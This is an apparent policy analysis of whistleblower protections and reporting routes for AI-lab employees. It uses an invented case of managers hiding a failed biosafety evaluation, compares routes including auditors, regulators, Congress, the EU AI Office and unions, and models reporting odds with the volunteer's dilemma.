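Even an auditor with broad access cannot read everything. Suppose a developer has 5,000 incident records from the past year, and one of them shows that managers ignored a serious warning. An auditor who reads 100 records at random has a 2% chance of finding it. After a short conversation with an employee who knows which record it is, the auditor would almost certainly find it.

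Staff can also tell an auditor about things that nobody wrote down. A test report may be correct that a model passed but omit that a manager stopped the test early, or replaced the team that had found a problem in an earlier test. The auditor could check either claim once it knew what to look for.

Employees may reasonably hesitate to help auditors after OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, its main technical contact for METR's investigation. He and the company disagree about why he was dismissed. The new laws do little to reassure employees. Illinois's whistleblower rules, which closely follow California's, protect reports to certain recipients, but the auditor that the same act requires is not one of them. An engineer who tells the attorney general about a skipped test is clearly protected, but if she tells the auditor, who may be better able to judge what the test would have shown, she is protected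 only if some other law applies.

California's AB 1405 protects the auditor's own staff. If a junior auditor sees her boss remove a damaging finding to please a client, she can report it to the attorney general, the Labor Commissioner or the agency that runs the registry. This protection is useful because audit firms have insiders too, but it does not help the developer's employee who provided the finding.

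Auditors can run interviews in ways that reduce the risk to their sources. If an auditor talks privately to two people and then asks for an obscure file, managers can easily guess who mentioned it. Guessing is much harder if the auditor talks to 40 people, chosen without the managers' help, and asks for many other files too. The auditor also needs permission to withhold interview notes from the developer, which Illinois does not guarantee.

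Illinois has until January 2028 to add auditors to its list of protected recipients and give them an explicit right to private interviews. Developers could include both protections in their contracts with auditors now. They would also need to tell employees exactly what they may discuss, since an employee who has to ask a manager's permission first is no longer anonymous.

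## One concealed test result followed through each route

Auditors, regulators and unions would each do something different with the same piece of evidence. An invented case makes them easier to compare.

In December 2026, a large AI developer in San Francisco tests a new model. In its published safety framework, the company promises to delay any model that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon until it has better safeguards. The test shows that the model gives that much help. Managers reclassify the result as "preliminary" and keep to the release date, three weeks away. Ten safety researchers, seven engineers and three contractors also know about the result. One of the safety researchers wants to stop the release. The company also sells its models in Europe.

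If the company goes ahead, it will probably break California's SB 53, which requires it to follow its own framework. It may break the law again when it publishes its required release report, which must summarize its risk assessments and their results. But it has no duty to report the test to the state as a critical safety incident, because the model has not harmed anyone.

### Inside the company

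The researcher can report the result through the company's anonymous channel or to a manager with authority to fix the problem. Either way, she can share the original test report because it stays inside the company. Only these internal recipients could stop the release the same day.

SB 53 protects her and the other nine safety researchers. California's general whistleblower law protects the engineers if they report a violation, although until the release the company could argue that it has not yet broken its promise. The contractors probably have no protection. LawAI is unsure whether companies will let all employees use the anonymous channel. If only the safety team has access, managers have ten suspects instead of twenty.

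### The attorney general and Congress

The same employees can report to the state attorney general. A confidentiality agreement cannot stop the researcher from handing over the test report, and federal trade-secret immunity covers a confidential report to a state official about a suspected violation. She should still talk to a lawyer first and send only the documents that show what happened, because a court may be less sympathetic if she copies thousands of unrelated files. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not require the attorney general to keep her identity confidential.

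The attorney general can subpoena the company and sue it. Under the text of SB 53 in AGORA, penalties for two violations would total at most $2 million, or 0.4% of a large developer's minimum annual revenue. The act does not let the state delay a model. The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction under another law, but would have only three weeks to prepare the case.

Telling Congress is legally riskier. SB 53 protects reports to a "federal authority", which LawAI thinks may not include members of Congress. California's general law also protects employees who give information to a public body conducting an investigation or hearing. The researcher would therefore be safer answering questions from a committee that is already investigating the company than writing to a senator on her own initiative.

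A committee can subpoena the test report and question the managers under oath, but it cannot fine the company or postpone the release. It is also unlikely to hold a hearing within three weeks. The chances of a hearing that soon could improve a little after Democrats take over both chambers in January. Lau and colleagues report that incoming chairs have promised investigations, and that Senator Ed Markey has joked about how many subpoenas Congress will issue.

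### The EU AI Office

Even the three contractors could use the AI Office's anonymous reporting tool, which Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026) describes as open to anyone with a professional connection to the company. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts supporting documents, which could include the test report. AIWI says in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) that only three staff members receive the reports, and that they need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI, which advised on the channel's policies, adds that it cannot verify these protections in practice.

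The San Francisco researcher would depend on that confidentiality because, as AIWI explains, her contract does not fall under EU law. The US trade-secret immunity covers disclosures to federal, state and local officials, so she might also be sued for sending the test report to Brussels. A colleague with an EU contract would be in a better position to report.

The AI Office has stronger powers than any other outside recipient. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the office bring in independent experts and request access to the source code when it evaluates a model. But AIWI says the office normally reports the results of an investigation after three months, and sometimes after six. By then the model would have been on the market for a long time.

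### A union

Suppose the company also recognizes a union. SB 53 does not list union representatives among its protected recipients, and US labor law probably does not protect a complaint only about danger to the public. The researcher would have a stronger claim if she complained that managers had overruled her professional judgment and that she feared punishment for objecting. Her confidentiality agreement would still cover the test report, so she should describe the dispute to the union without handing over the report.

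The union could not stop or delay the release unless the company had agreed to give staff that power, as some coal companies have for dangerous sections of a mine. The company would probably not have to bargain over a delay. But the union could find her a lawyer, send someone with her to a disciplinary interview and challenge her dismissal if its contract required just cause.

### An auditor or an embedded evaluator

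A contracted auditor who compared the original result with the framework would see that the company had broken its promise. No law yet requires the company to hire one, and an annual audit might not happen until eleven months after the release. Alicia Solow-Niederman, a technology law professor quoted in The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026), wants both third-party audits and review before deployment. In this case, only the review before deployment would come early enough to affect the release.

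An embedded evaluator could see the result on the day of the test and ask why its label had changed. Neither the evaluator nor the auditor could order the company to wait. They could warn its directors, or publish their findings if their agreements with the company allowed it.

Those agreements also determine what staff may show them. SB 53 would not protect the researcher if she gave either of them the test report, so she should get written permission first. The evaluator would also take a risk by speaking to the state. The company could respond by ending the evaluator's access, and LawAI notes that SB 53 does not protect evaluation providers from retaliation.

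### If the company has broken no rule

In a variant of this case, the model is just as dangerous, but the framework does not promise a delay at this level, and the company has broken no law and made no misleading statement.

The seven engineers lose their protection under California law. The ten safety researchers keep theirs if the danger is specific, substantial and catastrophic under the law's definition. Help with a biological weapon could well qualify. But the researchers can no longer count on the trade-secret immunity, because it requires a suspected violation of law.

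The attorney general can still receive a report and pass it on, but has no violation to sue over. An auditor hired to check compliance with the framework would correctly conclude that the company had complied. A congressional committee could still investigate, since it does not need evidence of a crime to ask questions.

The AI Office could also act, because Article 92 lets it evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk even if it does not suspect the company of breaking a rule. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Office can then use the European Commission's powers under Article 93 to ask for safeguards. It is the only recipient outside the company in this case with a clear legal path to changing how the model is released.

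The change makes less difference to the union and the embedded evaluator. They could not force a delay even when the company was breaking its promise, and they can still argue for one.

### The chance that anyone reports

All of this assumes that somebody reports the result. In the simplest model, each of n insiders reports with probability p, whatever the others do. The chance that everyone stays silent is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With twenty people who each have a 5% chance of reporting, that is about 64%.

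Protection and rewards raise p. If they doubled it to 10%, the chance of at least one report would rise to 88%. Managers can reduce the chance by telling fewer people. If only five people knew and p were 5%, it would fall to 23%. If the attorney general wanted a second witness before acting, the chance of getting at least two reports from the original twenty people, with p at 5%, would be only 26%.

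People may also keep quiet because they expect a colleague to speak. Diekmann (1985) analyzed situations like this in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. Everyone gains b if at least one person volunteers, and each volunteer loses a smaller amount, c. Here, b could be the relief of knowing that someone has warned the authorities.

Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, sets out the mathematics. Someone who reports gets b − c for certain. Someone who stays silent gets b if at least one of the other n − 1 people reports, and otherwise gets nothing. Let q be the probability that any one person stays silent. In equilibrium the two choices are worth the same:

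b − c = b(1 − q^(n−1))

This gives q^(n−1) = c/b. The chance that all n people stay silent is q^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). If c is half of b, that chance is 25% with two people and about 46% with ten. Each additional person makes the others less likely to report, which slightly outweighs the chance that the new person will.

| People who know | Chance of a report if each independently has a 5% chance of reporting | Chance of a report in the volunteer's dilemma, with c/b = 0.5 |
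|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 10% | 75% |
| 10 | 40% | 54% |
| 20 | 64% | 52% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

In the volunteer's dilemma, protection lowers c. If c fell from half of b to a fifth, the chance that at least one of twenty people reports would rise from 52% to 82%. A reward offsets c, and one larger than c would make reporting worthwhile whatever the others did. But b varies between people. An employee whose shares would lose value if the company delayed the model may not want anyone to report.

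Organizing could solve the dilemma. The twenty could choose one person to report and share her legal costs, although they could not share the damage to her career. They would also have to trust one another. If the researcher approached all nineteen colleagues and each had a 5% chance of telling a manager, the chance that at least one did would be 62%. With three colleagues it would be 14%, so she should start with a few people she trusts.

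### What the experiments found

Experiments support only part of the theory. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that people in larger groups volunteered less often, but those groups were less likely to end up with no volunteer. In Kopányi-Peuker's experiment, 648 people each received €10 if someone in their group volunteered, and volunteering cost €5 or €8. All 16 groups with about 15 or more members had a volunteer. At the higher cost, the theory predicted that a group of 15 would have a volunteer only about one time in five.

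Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) tested this in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, with more than 2,000 online workers who were rating comments for hate speech. Between 51% and 55% volunteered for extra work, whether their team had 3, 30 or 300 members. Team size did matter in another experiment, where the researchers told workers that volunteering served no purpose beyond the money. AI safety staff who care about the danger may therefore be less inclined to leave reporting to others than the model predicts. But the volunteers risked only a few euros or some of their time, while staff who report could be risking their careers.

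An experiment by Choo, Grimm and colleagues (2019), in *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility*, is closer to the invented case. Some players knew how much money was available to share and could reveal it to others who did not. When only one person could reveal the amount, close to 60% did. When two people could and neither stood to gain, only 20% of players did. If the two decided independently, the chance of at least one report would be 36%, lower than with a single insider. Reporting did not drop in this way when speaking up also benefited the whistleblower, which suggests that rewards can stop people from leaving it to a colleague.

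People may also wait too long. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment in which groups of three had two minutes to find a volunteer. About 84% succeeded, but in roughly two-thirds of those groups the volunteer came forward only at the last moment. If the safety researchers did the same, the attorney general might not hear about the model until the night before its release.

### After a dismissal

The 64% estimate assumes that twenty people decide independently, but a dismissal can frighten all of them at once. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the company has recently fired a critic, in which case nobody reports. Otherwise, each person has a 10% chance of reporting. Each person's average chance of reporting is still 5%, but the chance of at least one report falls from 64% to 44%.

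A dismissal can have this effect even if staff cannot tell whether it was retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues write that this uncertainty about one dismissal at OpenAI is "its own message to everyone still inside the company".

In the volunteer's dilemma, fear raises c, the cost of reporting. If that cost rose from 50% to 90% of the benefit, the chance that at least one of the twenty would report would fall from 52% to about 10%. If the cost exceeded the benefit, nobody would report.

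Workers can also become afraid to report because they expect their colleagues to stay silent. Hillenbrand and colleagues found that workers who expected others to volunteer were more likely to volunteer themselves, although in theory someone who expects silence from her colleagues has more reason to speak. One visible report that goes well might therefore encourage several more, and one firing might silence people whose own jobs were never at risk.

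### Adding an auditor

An auditor's chance of finding a problem depends on how many records show it, while the chance that someone reports it depends on how many people know about it and how much they mind. Suppose the company has 200 test records and an auditor reads 20 of them at random.

Only one record shows the reclassified result. The auditor has a 10% chance of reading that record, and there is a 64% chance that at least one of the twenty insiders will report the result. If the two checks are independent, there is a 68% chance that at least one of them reveals it.

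Suppose the testers have also fallen into a habit of stopping tests early, and 20 of the 200 records show this. Few people think this is worth risking their job over, so each of the twenty people has a 0.5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them does is about 10%, while the auditor has an 89% chance of reading at least one of the 20 records that show the habit.

Insiders are therefore better at exposing a single shocking decision, and auditors at finding a widespread shortcut that staff have come to accept. Both can miss a problem if managers frighten staff and alter the records. An auditor who keeps copies of the original results, or an embedded evaluator who sees them as they come in, would make this concealment harder.

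### The routes compared

The table covers the invented case under the laws in force in December 2026. Reliability is a judgment of how likely a good report, or the auditor's or evaluator's own work, is to lead to action.

| Route | Reach | Speed | Reliability | Cost to the speaker | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal channel | Safety team, and other employees if the company breaks a law | Hours to months | Low if the managers responsible control the response | High if they identify her | Management can stop the release |
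| State attorney general | Same employees | Weeks to years | Moderate if there is a violation, low otherwise | Moderate, with legal remedies for retaliation | Subpoenas, lawsuits and fines |
| Congress | Anyone, but protection is uncertain | Usually months | Low, because it depends on a committee's interest | High, especially after public testimony | Committee subpoenas, but no fines or delays |
| EU AI Office | Anyone professionally connected to the company, if it sells the model in the EU | Three to six months for results | Unproven | Low while she is anonymous, high for US staff if identified | Documents, evaluations, fines and withdrawal from the EU market |
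| Union | Workers it represents, mainly on working conditions | Days for advice, months for a contract | Fairly good for defending her, poor for stopping the release | Lower if colleagues act together | Only what its contract allows |
| Contracted auditor | Failures to follow the framework that appear in the records it sees | Up to a year | Good for widespread failures, poor for a single hidden one | Low if interviews are confidential, but no protection under SB 53 | None |
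| Embedded evaluator | Whatever its access agreement covers | Days | Moderate, but the company can end its access | None if it finds the result itself, possibly high if she hands it over | None |
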